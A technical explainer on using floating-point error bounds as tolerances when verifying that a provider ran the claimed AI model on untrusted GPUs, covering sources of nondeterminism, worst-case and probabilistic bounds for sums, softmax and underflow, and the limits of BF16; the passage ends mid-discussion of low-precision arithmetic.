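# Floating-point error bounds as tolerances for verifying AI inference on untrusted GPUs

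## Why honest GPUs disagree about the same computation

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits, so they have to round the result of nearly every arithmetic step. To check whether a company really ran the AI model it advertised, someone can repeat the calculation on another machine, but two machines that both do the job correctly seldom return the same digits. Numerical error analysis gives limits, called error bounds, on how far a rounded result can lie from the exact one. The checker can use an error bound as a tolerance, the largest difference from the checker's value at which the company's value still passes.

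### A client, a provider and a verifier

A client who pays for a named model cannot see which model the provider runs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what the provider might substitute: a smaller model from the same family (8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion), a fine-tuned variant, a model from another family, or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so costs less to serve. Providers might do this to save money and to return the first word faster, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that route only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which saves less money but leaves most responses unchanged.

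It is hard to say how often providers substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. Fingerprints are probabilistic, so these failures are evidence of substitution but not proof. The endpoints also came from only three of the 17 services the paper identified, so the failure rate may be different for the others.

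Fingerprints are meant for verifiers who lack the model's weights. A verifier who has them, because the model is open or the developer has shared them, can perform a stronger check by running the same input through the same model and comparing the numbers. In exact arithmetic, any difference would prove that the provider had computed something else. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the idealized case. On real hardware, a correct computation may not match bit for bit because of how floating-point numbers work.

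### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand:

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-b} \times 1.f$$

Here $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the stored exponent, $b$ is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents, and $1.f$ is the significand, which holds the digits. The leading 1 takes up no storage, and numbers very close to zero, called subnormals, lack it. The exponent sets the scale, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size.

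When the exact result of an addition or multiplication falls between two representable numbers, the usual rule picks the nearer one. The largest relative error that one such step can introduce is the unit roundoff, $u$, provided the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run most of the experiments described here, notes that virtually all mainstream computing systems have followed the IEEE 754 standard for this arithmetic since its adoption in 1985. AI hardware uses several formats, which divide their bits differently:

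| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite value | Unit roundoff $u$ | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $2^{-24}$ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | $2^{-11}$ | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $2^{-8}$ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | $2^{-4}$ | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | $2^{-3}$ | 0.25 |

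BF16, a common choice for running language models, keeps the range of FP32 but drops most of its digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 and which FP16 and BF16 both store as 1. FP8 has two versions, E4M3 and E5M2. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and the values that flow through a model, and E5M2 for gradients during training. A format's name doesn't fully determine its behaviour. *Golden Ruler* (2026) records that when the input 1000 overflows E4M3, one convention returns 448 and another returns NaN ("not a number"), and the published specification permits both.

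Honest GPUs can get different results from the same computation because they round in different places. Rounding makes the result of floating-point addition depend on the order of the terms. Badash and colleagues add the FP16 values 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives exactly 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first gives an exact sum of −65503, but neighbouring FP16 numbers at this size are 32 apart, so the result rounds back to −65504. Adding 65504 then gives 0, even though every step in both orders follows the floating-point standard.

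The effect of addition order is easy to see when large numbers cancel, but it also occurs in ordinary sums. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half that gap. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders.

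The number of possible answers to a floating-point sum grows quickly with the number of terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different sums.

### What changes the order

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of perhaps thousands of terms. A kernel, the program a GPU runs for one operation, splits that sum into pieces so that many cores can work at once, and the split determines the order of addition. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same product and choose one based on the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU.

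*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far these choices diverge. An autotuner, which times candidate kernel settings and keeps the fastest, chose the same setting on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single device changed the choice for 1 of the 9 shapes, because timing noise reordered candidates with nearly equal speeds.

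Batch size matters for a similar reason. Providers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the shape of the matrices, which can change the kernel or the way it splits the sum. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results should be mathematically identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The terms in each sum have magnitudes that total about two billion and mostly cancel, so the difference is less than one millionth of that total. A busy server forms larger batches than a quiet one, so a client who sends the same request twice can get different numbers back. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the same mechanism through attention, normalization and the sums that combine results from several GPUs.

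Results can also differ between library versions. NVIDIA guarantees that cuBLAS, its matrix library, will produce identical bits only when the version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software toolkit), the GPU architecture and the number of processor cores are all the same. This comes from documentation that a user quoted in an NVIDIA forum thread, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework, also doesn't guarantee reproducible results across releases or platforms, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026). In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested two CUDA upgrades on A100 GPUs. The upgrade from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing in any of the 29 layers sampled. But a 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes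 to the next, moved by 1 to 5% of their length between versions 11.8 and 12.1, which is a large difference for two honest runs.

Results can also differ between GPU models. Badash and colleagues report a four-term FP16 dot product that comes to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, where the exact answer is 0.002. They attribute such gaps to tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrix tiles and add up the products under rules that NVIDIA does not fully publish. They also found that the tensor cores of these two GPUs share one structure, so the order of addition set by the software may also contribute to the gap in this example. Functions such as exponentials can differ too, because IEEE 754 does not fix their results. Cankaya found that the special circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots can miss the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last digit.

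The resulting differences are tiny but almost universal. Cooper and colleagues computed seven FP32 matrix products with NVIDIA's own library on the three GPU models, and none of the products was identical on all three. When two GPUs disagreed on a product, 88 to 99% of the output elements differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. In BF16, the differences are large enough to change the generated text. Depending on the language model and benchmark, 31 to 100% of test problems produced different wording on at least one pair of GPUs, even though the model always chose its top-scoring next token rather than sampling at random.

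### Randomness and configuration

The causes described so far depend on the set-up, so repeating the set-up reproduces the same bits. Atomic additions can give different bits even when the set-up is the same. They let many cores add into one memory location without losing any contribution, but the additions happen in whatever order the cores finish, which changes from run to run. One NVIDIA library lets programmers choose among three settings for sums. The fastest permits atomics and doesn't guarantee repeatable results. The default uses a fixed tree of additions and repeats exactly on the same GPU. The strictest gives the same bits on different GPUs but takes 20 to 30% longer on large problems.

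Researchers dispute which kind of disagreement dominates in language models. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of summation to thread scheduling, which would make it essentially random. Thinking Machines argues that this is mostly wrong, because multiplying the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on one GPU gives the same bits every time, and a model's forward pass (the computation that produces the next token) usually contains no atomic additions. Results look random to the client because the batch size changes with the server's load.

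Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this on a wider range of systems. He ran models from several developers on rented GPUs with two standard inference programs, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, without enabling any determinism settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. For comparisons during text generation, he forced the same tokens on every run so that a different token could not change later numbers. The distance between repeated outputs was exactly zero when the GPU model, software versions, quantization method, batch size and division of work among GPUs were all fixed. Two GPUs of the same model, rented from different companies, also produced bit-identical outputs.

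The exceptions came from atomic operations, which Cankaya names as the only source of true randomness in his tests. One 8-billion-parameter model gave identical results on repeated runs under two integer quantization methods. When he switched off the default kernel for one of those methods, vLLM fell back on an older kernel containing atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged.

Adding requests to a batch usually changed the numbers for the first request, but the content of the added requests had no effect. During prompt processing, batch size had no effect on prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results. Running a model's layers on one GPU or splitting them across two or four made no difference.

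This is fairly good news for a verifier, because better records could remove a repeatable difference. According to Cankaya, the verifier must know the GPU model, the exact weights as deployed, how the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions with any custom kernels, and the batch size at each step. With this information, he could even predict the GPU's bits on an ordinary processor. His evidence covers only inference on NVIDIA hardware, and it assumes that the provider keeps and reports the records. A verifier who has a different GPU and no record of the batch size cannot in practice distinguish the resulting discrepancy from noise, even though it is deterministic.

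In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran small image classifiers on 75 platforms (64 CPUs and 11 GPUs). For one trained model and one input, they obtained up to 26 different softmax vectors (the final list of probabilities over the possible labels). Each CPU gave the same result every time, but results differed between CPUs, mainly because they process different numbers of values at once. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied even on the same machine. This happened because the software timed each available convolution algorithm once before the first inference and kept the fastest, so a brief delay could change which one it chose. One GPU used six different sequences of algorithms in 33 runs and produced four distinct results. The predicted label rarely changed, which is probably why accuracy figures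 had never revealed the problem. The study used a single version of TensorFlow, and its counts provide little evidence about current language models, but autotuners still choose algorithms by timing them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier who compares numbers has to choose a tolerance $\tau$ and accept the provider's value $y_P$ whenever it lies close enough to the verifier's own value $y_V$:

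$$|y_P - y_V| \le \tau$$

A false rejection occurs when an honest result falls outside the tolerance $\tau$, and a false acceptance occurs when a dishonest result falls inside it. Raising $\tau$ makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common.

Setting $\tau = 0$ means requiring bit-exact equality, which is useless across GPU models without a record of the provider's configuration. In the matrix tests by Cooper and colleagues, an honest provider with an L40S would have failed a check against an A100 on all seven products. But a tolerance wide enough for every honest configuration may be very wide. A verifier might have to let hidden states differ by 5% to accept a provider whose only difference is an old CUDA version. Rounding a weight to FP8 (E4M3) changes it by at most about 6%, and such errors partly cancel in a long sum, so an FP8 copy of the model could conceivably pass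 within the same tolerance. However, Cankaya found that quantization and precision changed outputs more than any other factor he varied, which suggests that there is often some gap between honest differences and dishonest ones.

How much cheating goes undetected when a test tolerates honest variation depends on the test. *API-TAIL* examines returned text rather than raw numbers, but it also has to trade false alarms against missed cheating, because honest providers differ in settings such as sampling temperature. Its threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5% for every legitimate configuration in its calibration set, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest. With 200 requests per audit, its probability of catching a provider that substituted a cheaper model on 10% of requests ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across the four main settings. An adapted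 rank-uniformity test, calibrated on the same honest variation, caught none of this cheating in the two settings where the comparison was possible.

These figures also describe a provider that doesn't try to hide its cheating. A provider that knows the tolerance can look for the cheapest computation that stays within it. Badash and colleagues object to treating hardware differences as "small enough" to ignore, because nobody has shown that this holds against an adversary. The tolerance must be larger than any difference an honest machine can produce and smaller than any difference a profitable cheat must produce, and such a number may not exist.

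## Error bounds for a single operation

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums, so the first tolerance a verifier needs is one for a sum. Numerical analysts start from a standard model of a single rounded step. If op stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, the computed result is

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \mathbin{\mathrm{op}} y) = (x \mathbin{\mathrm{op}} y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

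The verifier knows only that the relative error $\delta$ satisfies $|\delta| \le u$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff ($2^{-24}$ in FP32). The model leaves out overflow and underflow, where a result's magnitude is too large or too small for the format.

### The worst case for a sum

Suppose a GPU adds $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ from left to right. Write $s$ for the exact sum and $\hat{s}_k$ for the computed total after $k$ terms. Each addition takes the previous total, adds the next term and rounds:

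$$\hat{s}_k = (\hat{s}_{k-1} + x_k)(1+\delta_k)$$

The first term enters without any rounding, so there are $n-1$ rounding errors. For three terms, substituting the first total into the second gives

$$\hat{s} = x_1(1+\delta_2)(1+\delta_3) + x_2(1+\delta_2)(1+\delta_3) + x_3(1+\delta_3)$$

Early terms collect more factors than late ones because they sit in the total for longer, but no term collects more than $n-1$.

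The next step is to bound a product of $k$ such factors. The product is at most $(1+u)^k$, which is no more than $1/(1-ku)$, and at least $(1-u)^k$, which is no less than $1-ku$. It therefore differs from 1 by at most

$$\gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}, \qquad \text{provided } ku < 1$$

Each term $x_i$ is thus off by at most $\gamma_{n-1}|x_i|$, and adding up these errors gives the worst-case bound:

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

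*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for settling disputes over neural-network outputs, derives its tolerances from this inequality. The inequality suits a verifier who doesn't know which kernel the provider ran, because it holds for any order of addition. Adding $n$ numbers always takes $n-1$ additions, so no term can pass through more than that.

A verifier who knows the order of the additions can use a much tighter bound. If the GPU adds 4,096 terms in a balanced tree, each term passes through only 12 additions, so $\gamma_{12}$ replaces $\gamma_{4095}$. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving that an API response came from a committed model, uses the depth of the actual tree in this way.

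A dot product, $\sum x_i y_i$, has one more rounding per term, because the GPU may round each product before adding it. The bound becomes $\gamma_n \sum |x_i y_i|$. For an FP32 dot product of length 4,096,

$$nu = 2^{12} \times 2^{-24} = 2^{-12} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4}$$

and $\gamma_n$ is the same to two digits. Each individual step is accurate to about seven decimal digits, but the guarantee for the whole dot product is only three or four digits, and that is relative to $\sum |x_i y_i|$, which may be much larger than the answer.

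### Treating rounding errors as random

The worst case occurs only when every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes the total in the same direction. In practice, rounding errors usually differ in sign and partly cancel. If $n$ errors of size $u$ had random signs, their sum would typically be around $\sqrt{n}\,u$ rather than $nu$. Numerical analysts have long used this as a rule of thumb. Higham and Mary (2019) turned it into a theorem for the main operations of linear algebra in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*.

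They assume that the errors $\delta_j$ are independent random variables with mean zero. They don't assume any particular distribution, and $n$ need not be large. The proof takes the logarithm of the product $\prod(1+\delta_j)$, which turns it into a sum of $n$ small independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum can stray from its mean. Converting back from logarithms, the product differs from 1 by at most

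$$\tilde{\gamma}_n(\lambda) = \exp\!\left(\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\right) - 1 \approx \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$$

This limit can fail, but the chance of that is no more than

$$2\,e^{-\lambda^2(1-u)^2/2}$$

Subtracting this number from 1 gives $P(\lambda)$, the guaranteed chance that the limit holds. The verifier chooses $\lambda$. A larger value gives a wider bound and a smaller chance of failure. Yao and colleagues use $\lambda = 4$, for which $P$ is 99.93%. For the FP32 dot product of length 4,096, the probabilistic factor is then

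$$4 \times 64 \times 2^{-24} = 2^{-16} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is 16 times smaller than the worst-case factor.

The 99.93% probability applies to one product of rounding factors, but a dot product contains $n$ of them. Higham and Mary require all $n$ to stay within the bound at once, which gives a probability of at least $1 - n(1-P(\lambda))$. With $n = 4096$ and $\lambda = 4$, this expression is about −1.7, so it guarantees nothing. Yao and colleagues nevertheless apply the 99.93% to the whole sum.

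Their figure is roughly right, but it needs a different argument. The total error of a left-to-right sum is exactly

$$\hat{s} - s = \sum_{k=2}^{n} \delta_k\,(\hat{s}_{k-1} + x_k)$$

The coefficient of each $\delta_k$ depends only on earlier rounding errors and is at most $e^{nu}\sum|x_i|$ in absolute value. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows this kind of dependence, bounds the total error by $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u\,e^{nu}\sum|x_i|$ with a failure probability of $2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$ and no extra factor of $n$. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) applies Azuma's inequality to dot products. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) uses a bound of this form for sums in any order, in a tool that tests GPU kernels. At length 4,096 in FP32, the correction $e^{nu}$ is 1.00024, so the factor remains $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to two digits.

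The assumptions are harder to defend than the arithmetic. The probability describes a model in which rounding errors are random, but rounding to nearest isn't random, so the probability doesn't tell us how often an honest provider would fail if it repeated the computation. We can only hope that real errors across many different inputs behave similarly to those in the model.

Later work replaced the requirement of independence with a weaker one, mean independence, under which each error has mean zero given all the earlier ones. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that this condition holds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that depend on the distance to each neighbouring floating-point number. The condition remains an assumption for ordinary rounding.

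Evidence on typical data supports it fairly well. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 single-precision dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1. The bound with $\lambda = 1$, which is too small to guarantee anything, held in all but one case, and that case needed only $\lambda = 1.02$. The errors also grew like $\sqrt{n}$, so a bound that grows more slowly would need further assumptions.

With numbers between −1 and 1, the errors were much smaller and barely grew with $n$. In *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, Higham and Mary later proved much smaller bounds for random data whose mean is zero or close to it. Weights and activations in neural networks usually have mixed signs, so I expect even the probabilistic bound to be loose for them.

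In experiments, the model failed on two kinds of data. The first was a sum of 100 million non-negative numbers. After about a million terms, the running total was too large for many new terms to change it, so the errors were all downward and no longer had mean zero. The second was a dot product of constant vectors. Adding the same number repeatedly produces the same rounding error each time, until the total crosses a power of two. In both cases the error grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so a larger $\lambda$ would only have delayed the failure. A client could plausibly produce the second kind of data with a very repetitive prompt, and a verifier who wants a guarantee for such inputs has to use the worst-case bound.

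### When large terms cancel

Both bounds are multiples of $\sum |x_i y_i|$, the total size of the terms, and not of the answer. Dividing by the answer gives the relative error:

$$\frac{|\hat{s} - s|}{|s|} \le \gamma_n\,\frac{\sum |x_i y_i|}{\left|\sum x_i y_i\right|}$$

The fraction on the right is 1 when all terms have the same sign, and it has no upper limit when they cancel. Take 4,096 terms with an average size of 1. The worst-case bound is then about 1.0 and the probabilistic bound about 0.06, whatever the terms add up to:

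| Exact answer | Worst-case bound relative to the answer | Probabilistic bound relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (no cancellation) | 0.024% | 0.0015% |
| 64 (typical for random signs) | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 (heavy cancellation) | 100% | 6% |

In the last row, a provider could return 0 and pass the worst-case test. The bound has to allow this because an honest GPU could in principle make an error of that size, and the verifier can't distinguish the two cases from this one number.

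Cancellation also explains why a verifier can't use a fixed tolerance. Software tests usually accept a result $o$ against a reference $r$ when $|o - r| \le \mathrm{atol} + \mathrm{rtol}\,|r|$, with two constants chosen by hand. Shi emulated correct implementations of one BF16 normalization gradient and found the smallest constants that accepted them all. Ordinary random inputs needed 0.00625, and rows with almost no variation needed 0.125, 20 times as much. On inputs with a large common offset, which normalization has to subtract, tolerances tuned on earlier data rejected 30% of correct runs. Bounds computed from the inputs rejected none, although 270 of the 3,600 runs were inconclusive because the bounds could not rule out overflow.

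A model's weights can create cancellation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then set the output layer's biases to subtract the effect. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the rounding error in the outputs grew about a millionfold. A bound computed from the output layer's inputs would correctly grow in proportion. A dishonest party who both publishes and serves a model could therefore build a wide tolerance into the weights.

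### Building a bound for softmax

Many operations combine sums with other steps. Softmax, which turns a list of scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into probabilities, is a good example. A GPU finds the largest score $m$, subtracts it from every score, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides:

$$z_i = x_i - m, \qquad e_i = \exp(z_i), \qquad S = \sum_j e_j, \qquad y_i = e_i / S$$

Each step has two sources of error. Its inputs already carry errors from earlier steps, and the step adds a rounding error of its own. For a step $f$ whose inputs $a_1, a_2, \dots$ have errors of at most $\varepsilon_{a_1}, \varepsilon_{a_2}, \dots$, Yao and colleagues use

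$$\varepsilon_f \le \underbrace{\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right| \varepsilon_{a_i}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{u\,|f|}_{\text{fresh}}$$

The derivatives measure how strongly the step amplifies an error in each input. Sums and library functions have their own fresh terms. Finding the maximum involves no rounding, so the bounds for the other four steps are:

| Step | Inherited error | Fresh error |
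|---|---|---|
| $z_i = x_i - m$ | none | $u(\lvert x_i \rvert + \lvert m \rvert)$ |
| $e_i = \exp(z_i)$ | $e_i\,\varepsilon_{z_i}$ | $2u\,e_i$ |
| $S = \sum_j e_j$ | $(1+\tilde{\gamma}_{n-1})\sum_j \varepsilon_{e_j}$ | $\tilde{\gamma}_{n-1}\,S$ |
| $y_i = e_i/S$ | $\varepsilon_{e_i}/S + e_i\,\varepsilon_S/S^2$ | $u\,y_i$ |

The inherited error in the first row is zero because the bound covers only this operation and treats the scores as exact. This makes sense if both sides start from the same committed inputs.

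For example, with 4,096 FP32 scores between −10 and 10, the subtraction adds an absolute error of at most $20u$. The exponential turns this into a relative error of the same size and adds $2u$, so each $e_i$ has a relative error of at most $22u$. Because the exponentials are all positive, nothing cancels in the sum, so they contribute at most $22u$ to its relative error. Rounding in the additions contributes about $256u$ more, using $\lambda = 4$. The division combines the numerator's $22u$ with the denominator's $278u$ and adds $u$, for a total relative error in $y_i$ of $301u$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$. With the worst-case bound for the sum, the total would be about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Most of the error comes from rounding in the sum, but the subtraction would matter more with scores in the hundreds.

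The bound for the sum counts the errors of the exponentials in full, without reducing the factor of $n$ to $\sqrt{n}$, because errors with a common cause don't cancel. Shi gives a simple case in which a program rounds one number to BF16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds up the products. The rounding error of $2^{-9}$ is added 4,096 times, so the result is off by exactly 8. A bound that treats the 4,096 errors as independent is 1.42, so a check that used it would reject every correct run.

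Adding all the errors in full can also make the bound looser than necessary. When one score is far above the rest, its $e_i$ makes up nearly all of $S$, so an error in $e_i$ almost cancels when the GPU divides $e_i$ by $S$, but the bound counts that error twice.

The softmax bound has two other weaknesses. It drops terms of order $u^2$, which are negligible in FP32, so it isn't strictly proven. It also holds only if the exponential function is as accurate as assumed in the table. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, computes $\exp(z)$ by default as a power of 2, and rounding the new exponent adds an error that grows with $|z|$. Shi allows this function a relative error of $(4 + 2|z|)u$. At $z = -20$ that is $44u$ instead of $2u$, which would raise the total in the example from $301u$ to $385u$.

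### Comparing two rounded results

The bounds so far limit the distance between a computed value and the exact one. A verifier who recomputes the operation on another GPU doesn't have the exact value $y$, only a second rounded value. If both values lie within $B$ of $y$, then

$$|y_P - y_V| \le |y_P - y| + |y - y_V| \le 2B$$

In the earlier example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, one order gives a result that is 0.0043 too low and the other a result that is 0.0035 too high. The two results differ by 0.0078, which is more than either error. The worst-case bound $B$ for this sum is 0.0079, so a test that allowed a difference of $B$ instead of $2B$ would only just accept these results.

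In the final step of a dispute, the protocol of Yao and colleagues compares the provider's output with a reference computed in FP32 and rejects it if any element differs by more than one bound, $B$. An honest provider could in principle fail this test. If a manufacturer promises only that its exponential function is accurate to within $2u$, for example, one device could be $2u$ too high and another $2u$ too low. This is unlikely to happen often, since the differences Yao and colleagues measured between GPUs were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds for transformers. But the test as defined doesn't rule it out, and an honest provider who lost a dispute would also lose a deposit.

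Doubling the tolerance would close this gap, but it would also give a dishonest provider twice as much room to alter the result. A more accurate reference makes the doubling unnecessary. Shi compares kernels with a reference in FP64, whose unit roundoff is $2^{-53}$. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the reference's own worst-case factor is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so a tolerance of $B$ plus a tiny allowance is enough. Song also allows a single bound, and its proof system computes the reference in integer arithmetic from the provider's committed inputs.

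An inaccurate reference can make a test reject a correct kernel. For one element of a normalization gradient that Shi tested, the kernel returned 0.00146484, close to the FP64 value of about 0.00146491. PyTorch's BF16 reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the usual test rejected the kernel. Checking against an FP64 reference is more accurate, but on one GPU it took 5 to 14 milliseconds per kernel call, typically about 83 times as long as the call itself. That may be acceptable for one disputed operation but not for every operation in a model.

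### Tensors with millions of elements

With $\lambda = 4$, the chance that a single element exceeds the probabilistic bound is at most $2e^{-8}$, or about $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$. A 4,096 by 4,096 tensor has 16.8 million elements, so the guarantee allows up to about 11,000 failures on average in an honest result. A test that rejects the tensor if any element exceeds its bound, as Yao and colleagues do, therefore has no useful guarantee at $\lambda = 4$. The actual number of failures may be much lower. In Higham and Mary's experiments, $\lambda = 2.26$ was enough for everything except the two kinds of data that violate the model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will hold for other computations.

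The repair is cheap because the failure probability falls so quickly as $\lambda$ grows. The chance that at least one of $N$ elements fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, $2Ne^{-\lambda^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a target $p$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(2N/p)}$$

Shi uses $8N$ in place of $2N$, which leaves room for failures in intermediate steps. The theorem of Higham and Mary is more cautious still and counts every term of every dot product, which in a product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices means $4096^3$ terms. These choices make little difference to the bound:

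| Guarantee for FP32 dot products of length 4,096 | $\lambda$ | Bound as a multiple of $\sum \lvert x_i y_i \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| One element, failure chance $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Whole tensor, failure chance $10^{-6}$, Shi's formula | 8.1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Whole tensor, failure chance $10^{-6}$, Higham and Mary's theorem | 8.9 | $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Every element, worst case | – | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

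Covering the whole tensor roughly doubles the tolerance, to about an eighth of the worst-case bound. Covering a billion such tensors at once would raise Shi's $\lambda$ only to about 10.3.

Widening the tolerance seems to let few additional errors through. Shi planted faults in GPU kernels and compared failure targets of one in a million and one in a thousand. The one-in-a-thousand target, which allows a smaller $\lambda$ and so a tighter tolerance, caught only 21 more faulty runs across three kernel libraries, and no additional faults. The one-in-a-million target produced no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. These runs support the random-error model, but they shared many inputs, so they don't confirm a rate as low as one in a million.

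### When results become too small

The standard model assumes that rounding error is proportional to the result, which fails near zero. The smallest positive FP32 number is $2^{-149}$, and any positive result below half of that rounds to 0. The relative error is then 100%, not $u$. Underflow can make the error exceed even the worst-case bound $\gamma_n$. Higham and Mary factorized 1,164 matrices from real applications in double precision, and this happened for 25 of them.

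Song constructs an example from attention, the operation in which a language model averages earlier tokens' values $v_j$ using softmax weights. There are 1,025 tokens. The first has the top score and a value of 0. The other 1,024 have scores 104.5 lower and values of $2^{60}$. Each of their weights should be about $e^{-104.5} \approx 2^{-150.8}$, which is just small enough for FP32 to round it to 0. A correct kernel therefore returns 0. The exact answer is

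$$1024 \times 2^{60} \times 2^{-150.8} \approx 2^{-80.8}$$

which is small but well within the range of FP32. A purely relative bound would allow an error of a few millionths of this answer at most, and would reject the honest result.

The remedy is to add an absolute error $\eta$ to the model:

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \mathbin{\mathrm{op}} y) = (x \mathbin{\mathrm{op}} y)(1+\delta) + \eta, \qquad |\delta| \le u, \quad |\eta| \le 2^{-150}$$

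Murray notes that multiplication and division need the extra term, but addition doesn't if the hardware keeps subnormal numbers, because additions in that range are exact. Exponentials need one too. In Song's example, an error of $2^{-150}$ in each weight, multiplied by values that total $2^{70}$, allows an error of $2^{-80}$ in the output. That is slightly more than the exact answer, so the check accepts the 0 that an honest GPU returns.

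Values as large as $2^{60}$ are unrealistic, and the extra term is negligible for ordinary inputs. Song puts it below $2^{-104}$ for 32,000 tokens with values of at most 10. But a bound without this term could reject an honest result, even for less extreme inputs. For example, the sigmoid function at −90 should return about $8 \times 10^{-40}$, but Shi points out that a standard FP32 implementation may return 0 because an intermediate exponential overflows. Yao and colleagues exclude underflow from their analysis, so their bounds don't cover such cases.

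The right size for the extra term depends on the kernel. Some fast exponential instructions replace every subnormal result with 0, so the absolute error can reach $2^{-126}$, about 17 million times the usual limit. Song therefore requires the provider to declare in advance which version of the exponential it uses.

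## Low-precision hardware and the assumptions behind the bounds

The standard model of floating-point arithmetic assumes that a GPU rounds every addition to the nearest representable number. This is reasonably accurate for ordinary FP32 arithmetic, but providers mostly serve AI models in BF16 or smaller formats on tensor cores, which don't round their sums to nearest.

### Adding in BF16

BF16 has a unit roundoff of $u = 2^{-8}$, so $nu$ reaches 1 at $n = 256$ additions, and $\gamma_n = nu/(1-nu)$ is undefined from there on. The bound is already useless at 255 additions, where $\gamma_n = 255$ and it allows an error of up to 255 times the sum of the terms' absolute values.

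Jeannerod and Rump removed the restriction on $n$ in *Improved Error Bounds for Inner Products in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2013). They proved that $nu$ can replace $\gamma_n$ for a dot product of any length, added in any order, as long as each step rounds to nearest and nothing overflows or underflows. For 4,096 terms in BF16 this gives

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le 16 \sum |x_i y_i|$$

which is a valid bound but still no help to a verifier. A provider who skips the computation and returns 0 makes an error of at most $1 \times \sum |x_i y_i|$, so 0 always passes. The probabilistic factor with $\lambda = 4$ also exceeds 1 at this length, so it accepts 0 as well.

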